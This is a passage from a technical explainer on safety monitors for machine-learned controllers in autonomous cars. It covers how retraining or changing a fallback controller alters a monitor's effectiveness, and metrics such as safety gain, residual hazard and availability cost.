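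This happens when the network learns to avoid hazards that the monitor could have handled anyway. Suppose the old controller causes 80 easy hazards, of which the monitor catches 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it catches 20%. The monitor prevents 76 of 100 crashes, and 24 remain. The new controller causes only 20 easy hazards but 30 hard ones. The total number of hazards has halved, but the monitor prevents only 24 crashes, and 26 remain.

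Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect exists, without claiming how common it is. Their car was far from ready for the road, and they studied only one training run. They recommend assessing the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component.

Some earlier work still applies after the network is retrained. The TaxiNet monitor of Păsăreanu and colleagues allows for arbitrary errors by the network, so its proof still holds, and only the frequency of alarms has to be measured again. A box monitor has to be rebuilt, because the same neuron may respond to something else after retraining. Engineers need new runs with the retrained network to measure both error rates of a monitor learned from labelled runs, since the network will fail in different places.

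Changing the fallback controller affects which alarms come in time. In the braking example from the first section, a car at 20 metres per second needed 40 metres to stop and an alarm 20 steps ahead. If a new fallback controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car needs 50 metres and an alarm 25 steps ahead. An alarm at 45 metres, which used to be in time, now counts as a missed failure. Engineers can relabel their old recordings for the longer horizon, but they have to retrain the monitor and measure its miss rate again. They also have to test the handover in both directions, because the new fallback controller may return control to the network in new situations.

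### When lowering the risk is enough

Engineers often reply to such results that a monitor only has to make the system safer, not perfect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes safety monitors as a common way to limit how much of a complex system has to be highly trusted. The network itself can't realistically be perfect either, since failures of learned models are, according to Bensalem and colleagues, too easy to find.

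*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three quantities that make the reply measurable. *Safety gain* is the improvement in safety over the same system without the monitor, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the performance lost to the monitor's interventions. If every timely alarm prevents a failure, the monitor in the first section's table has, per 10,000 windows, a safety gain of 48 prevented failures, a residual hazard of 2 failures and an availability cost of 200 needless interventions.

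A positive safety gain is enough if the system would be acceptable without the monitor, as a slow warehouse robot might be, and if the monitor's interventions don't cause too much harm. Terrosi and colleagues left this risk of harm out of their simulation, but they note that hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

If a regulator allows the system to operate only because it has a monitor, the residual hazard has to meet the safety target. In the aviation example in the first section, a monitor that caught 96% of failures still fell far short of that target. A gain measured on ordinary traffic is also not enough for a filter that people are trying to evade.

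Updating a controller can make a system less safe even if the monitor reduces failures both before and after the update. In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor lowered the crash rate of all five controllers, but replacing the second controller with the fifth still made the car more dangerous.
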